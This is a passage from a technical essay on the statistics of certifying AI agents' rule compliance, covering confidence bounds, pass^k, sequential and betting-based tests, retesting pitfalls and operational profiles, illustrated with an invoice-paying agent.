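where P(x) is the probability that task x comes up, and v(x) is the probability that the agent breaks the rule on that task. Determinism forces each v(x) to be either 0 or 1, but it doesn't make the average any smaller. A deterministic agent that always breaks the payment cap on 500 of the month's 10,000 tasks still has a 95% chance of passing a check on a randomly chosen one. After a pass, it is certain to handle that task correctly again, but it will fail on 500 of the other 9,999.

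The guarantee for the tested task also has little practical value, because the exact input will hardly ever recur. The next invoice will have a new number and date, and the ledger will have changed. Auditors can use a "test of one" for an ordinary program because they can see in the code which transactions it treats the same way. Nobody can yet reliably identify such groups from a model's weights. An agent could therefore count as deterministic under the draft Annex 22 and still break the cap on every invoice in a foreign currency.

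A fixed seed can also hide a harmful output that appears only once in thousands of samples. But determinism does save some testing effort, because the tester learns nothing new from repeating an identical scenario and can use a different invoice for each run.

### Replay, debugging and the audit trail

Determinism is more useful after something has gone wrong. To replay a run in which the invoice agent paid the wrong supplier, an engineer needs the original input, seed, tool results and server configuration. Even these may not be enough on an ordinary server. Qin and colleagues point out that the result can depend on the load and stored work at the time of the original request.

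Determinism also lets developers rerun old cases after changing the agent's instructions and attribute any difference to the change rather than to the server's load. This is why Cooper and colleagues list automated software testing among its uses. But a different result on one invoice doesn't show that the new instructions are better, since even an irrelevant change of wording can alter the result when two options are nearly tied. Comparing average performance still takes many cases or runs. On the flight-delay task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that detecting the largest differences they saw between agents on the same model would take 39 to 113 runs per agent.

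Auditors can use exact replay to confirm that a recorded model and input produced a recorded response. Cooper and colleagues argue that firms in finance, healthcare and law need this ability. Replay depends on a complete record, and agreement between runs cannot show that the record is complete. Khatchadourian took the logs of 48 runs that agreed perfectly and deleted the first tool call from each. The shortened logs still agreed perfectly. A check for required tools caught the deletion in 24 logs. Comparing the logs with a second record, made as each tool finished, caught it in all 48. The company could similarly compare the invoice agent's log with the bank's list of payments.

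## How many clean runs justify a pass

A clean result is a test in which no run broke the rule. It makes high violation rates implausible, but it cannot show that the rate is zero. A short calculation gives the highest rate that is still plausible. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's real work, and that the grader (the program, model or person that judges each run afterwards) catches every violation.

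### The rule of three

If an agent breaks a rule with probability p in each run, the probability that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, a tester excludes any value of p that would make the clean result less than 5% likely. The borderline value is the upper bound, the highest violation rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) credits the seminal discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that observing no events does not imply zero risk.

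Solving the equation for n gives the number of clean runs needed to exclude a given rate. The last two columns apply it to the invoice agent and its 10,000 tasks a month:

| Rate to exclude | Clean runs needed | Violations a month at that rate | Time the agent takes to do that many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 500 | under a day |
| 1% | 299 | 100 | about a day |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 | 9 days |
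| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 | 3 months |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 0.01 | 25 years |

Suppose the agent completes 300 test runs without breaking the payment cap. The upper bound is 0.99%, so the company still can't exclude a rate that would produce about 100 violations a month. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 runs are too few to show it. Even a month of 10,000 clean runs would leave a bound of 0.03%, or three violations a month.

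A grader who misses violations needs more clean runs to justify a pass. By the calculation in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), a grader who misses half of all violations needs about 119 clean runs to rule out a 5% violation rate, instead of 59.

The company may also want to check several rules in the same 300 runs. If no run breaks the payment cap, the personal-data rule or the confirmation rule, it can treat a breach of any of them as one kind of violation, and the 1% bound covers all three together. If some runs break the confirmation rule and the company still wants to certify the rules that came out clean, it has several chances to certify a rule wrongly. The standard correction for M kinds of violation, which Colombi and colleagues use as their starting point, replaces 3/n with ln(M/0.05)/n. For three rules and 300 runs, this gives 1.4%.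 M has to include all three rules, because counting only the clean ones makes the bound too low.

### When some runs break the rule

The Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934, extends the calculation to tests with violations. If k of n runs broke the rule, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer violations would be only 5% likely:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. With k = 0, the equation reduces to the one for clean results. One violation in 300 runs gives a bound of 1.57%, nearly five times the observed rate of 0.33%, and two violations give a bound of 2.1%. If an auditor samples 60 items with a tolerable rate of 5%, finding no deviations gives a bound of 4.9%, just under the limit, but finding one raises it to 7.7%.

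A different formula would not help much. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) points out that for a fixed number of trials, the test behind this bound is the most powerful of its kind. Two alternative bounds did no better in any of the 21 settings it compares.

The company can use the same equation to plan a test that allows one violation. To exclude a 1% violation rate with 95% confidence, it needs 299 runs if it allows no violations and 473 if it allows one. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control programs trained by trial and error, gives 45 and 77 runs for a 5% rate at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, the numbers are 59 and 93.

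The company has to choose its plan before the test. If it planned 299 clean runs, saw one violation and then switched to the 473-run plan, an agent with a 1% violation rate would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues for publicly fixing the acceptable failure rate, and the range of inputs it applies to, in advance. Anyone can then calculate how many runs a developer needs for a given confidence level. The EU AI Act also requires thresholds to be defined beforehand, but it doesn't give numbers.

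### The risk of failing a good agent

A test can go wrong by passing an agent whose violation rate is above the limit, or by failing one whose rate is comfortably below it. Quality engineers call these the consumer's risk and the producer's risk. All the plans in the next table hold the consumer's risk at 5% for a limit of 1%, but they differ greatly in how they treat better agents:

| Violations allowed | Runs | Chance of passing at a 1% rate | At 0.5% | At 0.1% |
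|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 5% | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | about 1,940 | 5% | 82% | over 99.9% |

A test's power is its chance of passing an agent with a given acceptable violation rate. Requiring zero violations keeps the test short, but it fails a quarter of agents whose rate is only a tenth of the limit. A power calculation finds the smallest test that keeps the risks of passing a bad agent and failing a good one acceptably low. If the company expects a violation rate near 0.1%, the 473-run plan gives the agent a 92% chance of passing. If the rate is nearer 0.5%, a power of 80% takes about 1,940 runs, and somebody has to accept that an agent can pass with up to 12 recorded violations.

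The 5% in these plans is the share of bad agents that pass, which can differ widely from the share of passing agents that are bad. Suppose developers submit 100 versions of the invoice agent to the 299-run test. Ninety are bad, with a violation rate of 1%, and ten are good, with a rate of 0.1%. On average, 4.5 bad versions and 7.4 good ones pass, so 38% of the passing versions are bad. *Certified by Abstention* draws a similar distinction about its own guarantees. They limit how often the procedure issues a wrong certificate, but a user experiences the error rate among the certificates it issues.

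### Why pass^k is weak evidence of compliance

Developers often summarise repeated runs of an agent with two scores. The score pass@k estimates the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k the probability that all k succeed. For a task on which each attempt succeeds with probability θ, they are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ and pass^k = θᵏ

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a more than 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs (pass@8), but only a 17% chance of succeeding in all eight (pass^8). On 48 multi-stage analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% of the tasks, but all three times on only 31%.

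The first score suits work such as programming, where a developer can test several attempts and keep the one that works. The invoice agent's payments all take effect, so only pass^k is relevant to compliance. Its value depends on the estimation method. The usual method takes c successes in n runs and calculates C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), eight successes in ten runs give a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* instead raises the observed success rate to the power k, which would give 17% for the same ten runs. The usual method is correct on average over many tests, but with ten runs and k = 8 it can only produce 0, 2.2, 20 or 100%.

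When k is small, an agent can get a perfect score and still break rules often. An agent with a 5% violation rate has an 86% chance of three clean runs, and one with a 1% rate has a 97% chance. A pass^3 of 100% on 20 tasks amounts to 60 clean runs, which puts the upper bound on the violation rate at 4.9% at best, since repeated runs of one task provide less information than runs of different tasks. The usual standard error formula misses this uncertainty because it gives zero when every run succeeds, even if the true success rate is below 100%, a problem that *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns about for pass@k.

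The definition of success matters too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts a run as successful if the final database exactly matches the expected one. This is a strict test of whether the agent completed the task, but it could miss a disclosure of personal data that doesn't change the database.

For the company, the relevant k is the number of tasks the agent will do. A 95% chance of a month without a violation is a pass^10,000 of 95%, which requires a violation rate of about 1 in 195,000. Showing this from clean runs alone would take about 584,000 runs, nearly five years of the agent's work.

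### What existing test suites can certify

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to eight published suites of test prompts, most of which try to elicit harmful answers from a model. Kaur calls the chance that a model with a given harm rate produces no harmful answers the false-certification probability. It is simply (1 − p)ⁿ, and recomputing it gives the same figures as Kaur's:

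| Prompts | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (XSTest) | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| 2,100 (SafetyBench) | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% | 97.9% |
| 100,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 36.8% |

The table compares only the suites' sizes, because they measure different things. XSTest, for example, checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. At an assumed harm rate of 1%, seven of the eight suites are large enough to keep false certification below 5%, but none is large enough at 0.1%.

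Kaur distinguishes bounding one model's harm rate from comparing two models, which is harder. Detecting a difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model. A suite large enough to put a useful bound on one model's harm rate can therefore be too small to show that a new version is an improvement.

Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift someone's opinion. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%. The chance of a clean result on 520 prompts is 59.4% at the higher rate and 77.1% at the lower one, so the likelihood ratio, the first chance divided by the second, is 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%. If the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073 and the probability of the higher rate falls to 7%.

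One harmful answer in 520 shifts the odds towards the higher rate by a factor of 1.54 when the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. When they are 1% and 0.5%, it favours the lower rate, because a rate of 1% would have produced about five harmful answers. Kaur correctly describes the clean result as the stronger evidence in the second case, by a factor of 1.4. But both results favour the lower rate there, so this doesn't mean that a clean test can cancel out a failure.

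Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to derive a violation rate below which testing stops being useful. A tester who requires a clean result to at least halve the odds of a rate p compared with p/2 needs about ln 2 / (0.5p) trials, assuming the trials are roughly independent and the scoring rule is fixed. With a limit of 100,000 trials, a clean result can meet that standard only if p is at least 0.693 / 50,000, or about 1.4 in 100,000. At that rate, the invoice agent would commit one violation every seven months.

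Halving the odds is a lenient standard, since someone who starts at 50% only moves to 33%. Requiring a tenfold change raises the limit to 4.6 in 100,000, and the ordinary 95% bound puts it at 3 in 100,000. The choice of standard moves the limit by a factor of about three, but none of these standards lowers it to one in a million. Kaur suggests basing the standard on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates seem equally likely at the start, a clean result has to cut the odds a hundredfold. This takes 915 clean trials at a rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

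A test that better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones could shift the limit much further. If expert attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign would cut the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains. Kaur chose these success rates for illustration. A tester would have to try the attack on models known to be unsafe to learn the real rates, and few developers report doing this.

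### The older argument about ultra-high reliability

Aviation reached this limit decades earlier. In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which considered flight software whose probability of failing on a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. Software that just met this requirement would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement didn't make testing practical either. For six experimental programs, they estimated that finding just the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the requirement would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

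Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treat the failure rate as uncertain and update a prior opinion about it as evidence arrives. If an observer starts with no particular opinion and sees a system run for some time without failing, the system has only a 50:50 chance of running that long again. The equivalent for counted runs assumes that every violation rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at first. After n clean runs, the probability that the next m are also clean is then (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). After 300 clean test runs, the invoice agent would have a 2.9% chance of a clean month. For a 50:50 chance, it would need about 10,000 clean runs, as many as the month contains.

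Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input an hour needs 32 years of testing to reach their target, and one that receives one input a month needs 16 days. The invoice agent benefits from this exception because the company can run many copies at once on simulated invoices. With 1,000 copies and five minutes per run, the three million runs needed to exclude a one-in-a-million rate would take about ten days, and someone would have to pay for and grade every run.

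In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier argument and accepted that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible. They argued that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator and the program that judges the results can be trusted. They also denied having set a universal numerical limit, although other writers had credited them with figures such as 1 in 10,000. How much testers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

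### Starting from prior evidence

A company usually has some evidence before a test and could try to combine the two, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this would make up for what the test alone can't show. If a developer's last ten systems all met a standard and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is 11/12, or 92%, which is far too low to support a claim about one-in-a-million failures. Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how confident someone must be beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has an even chance of running for a million more. In one of their examples, that person already had to put the chance of reaching a million hours at 46%, so the test added almost nothing.

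Later researchers found that prior evidence could contribute more when targets were moderate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a method for self-driving cars called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor rarely has grounds for a complete prior distribution, but may be able to defend a partial statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". The method uses the distribution that fits this statement and gives the most pessimistic answer.

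For a clean result, their formula is simple. Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let p be the higher rate that the company wants to exclude. After n clean runs, the confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that the invoice agent's violation rate is at most 0.1%, and already has some reason to believe it is at most 0.01%. If the company is 90% confident of that lower rate before testing, a Bayesian calculation requires 830 clean runs. At 80% it requires 1,731, and at 50% it requires 3,270, which is more than the 2,995 required by the classical calculation. In the classical calculation, 95% confidence means that an agent with a violation rate above 0.1% would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean result. In the Bayesian calculation, it means a 95% probability that the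 rate is at most 0.1%, and that probability is only as reliable as the company's prior belief.

Small differences in how an assessor states their initial beliefs can change the answer by a factor of ten. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many clean runs it takes to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also be clean. An assessor who considers all failure rates equally likely needs 4,602. If the assessor specifies only the probabilities which that distribution gives to three broad ranges of failure rates, and assumes the worst within each range, the number rises to 46,861. If one run fails, the totals needed are 9,229 and 52,320. Testing may even be futile if the assessor starts with too little confidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated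 Tests*, found that favourable results can then eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence, particularly when the runs may not be independent.

The most persuasive prior evidence would come from parts of a system that engineers can verify directly. Zhao, Salako and colleagues note that nobody can prove a self-driving car's learned components correct, but the car may have a simple safety monitor that conventional methods can check. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that ruling out a one-in-a-billion failure rate in an ordinary program by sampling takes about three billion clean runs. No sampling is necessary if a proof covers all inputs except a group that comes up less than once in a billion times. Nobody can yet write such a proof for the language model that pays the invoices, but a program that adds up the day's payments and refuses any that would exceed the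 cap is small enough to verify.

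## Deciding between pass, fail and not enough evidence

A company turns a measured violation rate into a verdict by comparing it with a limit. If the limit is 1%, the invoice agent passes after 300 runs with no violations but not after 300 runs with one. One violation doesn't show that the agent is over the limit, since an agent well below it can easily have one in 300 runs. To show with the same confidence that the rate is above 1%, the company would have to see at least seven violations. With one to six, it doesn't have enough evidence to pass or fail the agent.

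### A verdict with three values

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a testing program for agents, gives this middle outcome its own verdict. The developer runs the agent n times and calculates a 95% confidence interval for its success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above a threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the interval contains the threshold, the verdict is inconclusive. The program uses the Wilson interval:

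(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed success rate, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. In Bhardwaj's example the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. With 50 runs the formula gives 0.871 ± 0.085, and with 200 runs it gives 0.892 ± 0.042:

| Runs | Successes | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6 to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
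| 100 | 90 | 82.6 to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1 to 93.4% | Pass |

The agent passes only narrowly at 200 runs. With 179 successes, the interval would start at 84.5% and the verdict would be inconclusive. Even with 180 successes, the exact Clopper-Pearson interval starts just below 85%, so a tester who saw the results first could choose the formula that gave the verdict they wanted. The verdict also depends on luck, because an agent whose true success rate is 90% has only a 56% chance of reaching 180 successes in 200 runs.

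### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

A fixed number of runs can be wasteful. If an agent fails five of its first nine runs, the remaining 191 of a planned 200 are hardly necessary. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test that can stop after any run. The test compares two hypotheses and keeps a running score of which one explains the results better.

Bhardwaj applies it to an acceptable agent that succeeds 90% of the time and an unacceptable one that succeeds 80% of the time. A success is less likely from the unacceptable agent, so it changes the score by ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118. A failure is twice as likely from the unacceptable agent, so it adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693. Testing continues until the score crosses one of two boundaries:

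pass at ln(β / (1 − α)), fail at ln((1 − β) / α)

Here α is the risk of failing the acceptable agent and β the risk of passing the unacceptable one. With α at 5% and β at 10%, the boundaries are −2.25 and +2.89. One possible series of results goes like this:

| After run | Latest results | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 successes | −0.35 |
| 4 | 1 failure | +0.34 |
| 10 | 6 successes | −0.37 |
| 11 | 1 failure | +0.33 |
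| 33 | 22 successes | −2.26, pass |

Without the two failures, the agent would have passed after 20 runs. Each failure takes about six successes to offset. By Wald's formulas, this test takes about 54 runs on average, whether the agent is acceptable or not (Bhardwaj gives 52 and 34 for the two cases, which don't match the formulas). A test with a fixed number of runs and the same risks takes about 100. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average when one of the two hypotheses is true.

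For the payment cap, the company might test a violation rate of 0.1% against one of 1%, with the same risks as the 473-run plan that allows one violation. The agent would pass after 322 runs with no violations, or after 578 runs if there had been only one. It would fail if a second violation occurred within the first 237 runs. An agent with a 0.1% violation rate has a 72% chance of passing at run 322.

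Mixed results can keep the score between the boundaries for a long time. Testers therefore set a maximum number of runs, and a test that reaches it ends undecided. The error rates depend on the runs being independent and the agent staying the same. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, warns that the decision to stop can be invalid if testers choose tasks based on earlier results or if the model changes during the test. Bhardwaj adds that some providers store their answers to identical inputs. If a provider returns the same stored answer in twenty runs, testers have only one independent result.

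Bhardwaj's experiments show how much a sequential test can save, but not how well it detects a problem. They covered four models doing small tasks in online shopping, customer support and programming. The sequential test took 22 runs per check instead of 100 and cut the average cost from 29 cents to 6. But every run succeeded, so each test passed in the fewest possible runs, and the measured power was zero because there was no drop in the success rate to detect.

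A second method summarised each run in 14 numbers, such as its length, cost and use of tools, and detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time with about 20 runs. Such a change could justify a closer look at the invoice agent, but it is not itself a violation. The full system cut the cost to zero by analysing stored runs. That works for checking past behaviour, but as Bhardwaj acknowledges, finding out whether a new version is worse requires running it.

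### Looking at the results after every run

Testers often watch results as they arrive and stop when the results look good. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval has its stated reliability only if testers choose the number of runs in advance. If the company extends its 299-run test to 473 runs after one violation and to 628 after two, an agent with a 1% violation rate passes 9.3% of the time instead of 5%.

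A confidence sequence solves this by giving a new interval after every run, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple recipe. It divides the permitted error δ among all possible looks, so that the look after run n gets δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ. The interval then extends on either side of the observed rate by

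bₙ = √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n)

The method is easy to calculate but requires many runs. An agent with 90% observed success would need about 4,200 runs, instead of 200, to clear the 85% threshold. After 300 runs without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate would still be 16%.

Methods based on betting do much better at low rates. To rule out a violation rate of 1% or more, the company could start with a score of 1, multiply it by 0.999/0.99 after each clean run, and multiply it by 0.1 after each violation. If the true rate is 1%, the average factor is 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. At a higher rate, it shrinks on average. In both cases, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

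The company can therefore check the score after every run and pass the agent when it reaches 20:

| Violations seen | Runs to pass, fixed plan | Runs to pass, checking after every run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |

Doing the same calculation for every possible rate, and keeping only the rates it has not ruled out, gives a confidence sequence.

### Testing until the agent passes

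Ordinary software tests give a company little protection against a lucky or unlucky result. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), an agent is allowed to read documents from only two websites. The test runs the agent once and checks the address of each document it read. A developer who sees a test like this fail may simply run it again.

Repeating a longer test has the same effect. An agent with a 5% violation rate has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of passing a test that requires 20 clean runs. If the company allows three attempts, the agent's chance of passing at least once is 74% (1 − (1 − 0.358)³). If the company keeps going until it sees 20 clean runs in a row, the agent is certain to pass eventually, after an average of 36 runs. Rewording the agent's instructions between attempts doesn't help unless the new wording lowers the violation rate.

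The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) calls this practice "testing into compliance" and describes it as unscientific. Under the guidance, a laboratory should set the maximum number of retests in advance and not change it based on the results. At a predetermined point, the laboratory should stop testing and evaluate the batch. It should report every result, and a passing retest does not cancel the original failure unless the laboratory finds an error in the first test. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, traces the duty to investigate before retesting to a 1993 court decision against Barr Laboratories.

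The FDA allows some discretion when an investigation finds no cause. In its example, a drug must contain 90 to 110% of the stated amount, and the first test gives 89.5%. Seven retests all give about 99% and nothing in production looks unusual, so the quality unit may conclude that the first result didn't reflect the batch. The same reasoning would be a mistake with an agent. If the invoice agent discloses an employee's address once and then completes twenty clean runs, the disclosure still happened, and an agent with a 5% violation rate would often produce this pattern. The company should discard the violation only if it finds a fault in the test itself, such as a grading error.

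A company can still allow retests if it divides the 5% risk among them. With three attempts and a 5% limit on the violation rate, each attempt requires 80 clean runs instead of 59. The company can also leave the number of attempts open by giving the first one a risk of 2.5% and halving the risk each time. The first three attempts then require 72, 86 and 99 clean runs, and each later attempt requires about 14 more than the one before it.

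### Many controls and many versions

Testing more controls also raises the chance that at least one passes wrongly. Suppose a company tests 20 controls separately, and the agent's violation rate is exactly at the limit for each. If each test has a 5% chance of a wrong pass and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 64%. The standard correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 20 controls with a limit of 1%, each control then needs 597 clean runs instead of 299, only about twice as many.

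Holm's method gives the same protection but can certify more controls. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and compares the strongest with 5%/M, where M is the number of controls, the next with 5%/(M − 1), and so on. It stops at the first result that misses its limit. Suppose the company has separate clean tests of different lengths for three of its rules:

| Rule | Clean runs | Chance of this result at a 1% rate | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit |
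|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 500 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Payment cap | 400 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Confirmation | 310 | 4.4% | 1.7% | 5.0% |

The Bonferroni correction certifies only the personal-data rule, while Holm's method certifies all three. Another paper titled *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), on coding agents, fixed its plan in advance and used Holm's method for comparisons across six test conditions.

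The company needs no such correction if it approves the agent only when every control passes, because an agent that breaks one rule too often must still pass the test for that rule, which it does at most 5% of the time. However, requiring every control to pass makes good agents more likely to be rejected. An agent with a 92% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only a 19% chance of passing them all.

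A correction can also guard against the less important error. Bhardwaj applies Holm's method when checking whether a new version of an agent is worse than the old one. A significant result there means the new version fails, so the correction reduces false alarms about good versions but makes bad ones harder to catch. A company concerned about compliance should first check which error its correction controls.

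Choosing the best of several versions is another form of retesting. If a developer writes ten prompts that all leave the agent with a 5% violation rate and tests each in 20 runs, there is a 99% chance that at least one will show no violations. Correcting for ten candidates would take 104 clean runs of each, or 1,040 in total. Picking a winner from the original 200 runs and then requiring 59 new clean runs from that version alone would take only 259. The new runs give an unbiased test because they weren't used to choose the version.

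*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that repeatedly propose new versions of themselves. Its method, BranchCert, accepts a named candidate, concludes that no candidate is good enough, or reports that it is undecided, in which case the current version stays. It divides the permitted error among the candidates and rounds, and uses confidence sequences to stop early. All candidates share one random order of tasks, so the current version has to be scored on each task only once.

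In six recorded series in which a model rewrote its own instructions, BranchCert needed an average of 19.4% of the possible scores and made no wrong decisions. Its guarantee covers only the fixed set of tasks in each round, so a version it accepts could still break a rule on an invoice unlike any in that set.

### Giving the auditor a yes or no

An auditor may reject "undecided" as an answer because a control either works or doesn't. Laboratories face the same demand for a definite answer when they certify products from uncertain measurements, and they meet it with a decision rule, which states how they turn a measurement into a verdict. According to Eurachem's *ILAC publishes revision of ILAC Guidance on Conformity and Decision Rules*, the international standard for testing laboratories recognises that no single rule suits every case.

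The simplest rule compares the measured result with the limit and ignores uncertainty. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2022) says the testing company reports a pass or a fail this way unless a standard or the customer requires something else. This can work when measurements are precise. If a company applied the rule to an agent that must succeed in at least 85% of runs, nine successes in ten runs would pass, and an agent whose true success rate is exactly 85% would pass about half the time even in a long test. A stricter laboratory can use a guard band, which is a safety margin between the limit and the results it accepts. Requiring the whole confidence interval to be above the threshold has the same effect, with a margin that shrinks as the number of runs grows.

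*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) gives a clear verdict and also reports where evidence is missing. Zhu and Chang tested how often a fault detector wrongly flagged healthy parts of a simulated system. It flagged none of 20, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. This was below the 20% limit they had set beforehand, so they reported that the detector met the limit. They also reported that 18 of the 72 combinations of part and operating condition had too little data for a verdict, instead of counting them as passes or leaving them out.

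*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. The plan should cover undecided results as well. Bhardwaj sends them to a person for review, reasoning that a team may prefer to accept some of them with human oversight. But this could let agents at or above the limit pass much more often. In the 300-run test with a 1% limit, an agent with a violation rate of exactly 1% gets an undecided result 92% of the time. If the reviewer approves every such case, that agent passes 97% of the time, and one with a 2% rate passes 61% of the time.

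For compliance, it is safer to treat an undecided result as "not passed", because the company has not shown the auditor that the control works. The company should still record undecided and failed results separately, since a failed agent needs repair but an undecided one may only need more runs.

For the payment cap, the company could commit in writing to using the betting score, with a 1% limit on the violation rate and a maximum of 842 runs. The agent passes if its score reaches 20 within those runs; otherwise, it does not pass. An agent with a violation rate of 0.1% would pass 96% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% or more would pass at most 5% of the time.

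## What the test runs represent and how they are graded

The invoice agent could pass the 842-run test and still break the payment cap too often in use. The test runs might differ from its real work or be near-copies of one another, or the grader might miss violations. None of these problems would show up in the formulas, which take the numbers of runs and violations as given.

### The operational profile

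An operational profile is the distribution of tasks, users and conditions that an agent encounters in use. Software engineers have long treated a failure rate as a property of a program together with its profile, and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues for treating the reliability of language models the same way. If an invoice agent passes at a company that pays mostly domestic suppliers, the result is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform at a company that pays mostly foreign ones.

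The number of faults in a system is a poor guide to its failure rate, because some faults hardly ever cause failures. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

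Tests for finding faults therefore need different scenarios from tests for accepting a system. A fault-finding test concentrates on hard or suspicious cases, such as the 41 business tasks of Sadon and colleagues, each of which contains something to mislead the agent. An acceptance test draws its cases from the operational profile. For the invoice agent, the company could take a random sample of recent invoices, with the usual share of poor scans, duplicates and foreign currencies.

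The profile has to cover the form of a task as well as its subject. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only a prompt's format shifted an older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. If the company rewrites every sampled invoice in one tidy layout, it tests the right tasks in a form the agent will rarely encounter.

A clean result puts no limit on the violation rate under a different profile unless there is some reason to connect the two. In Kaur's extreme case, all the harm comes from a kind of input that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of real use. Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 with one another but less than 0.06 with the real queries. The test prompts may still resemble what real attackers write, but Kaur could not check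 this because no large public collection of attacks exists.

### Repeated runs and new scenarios

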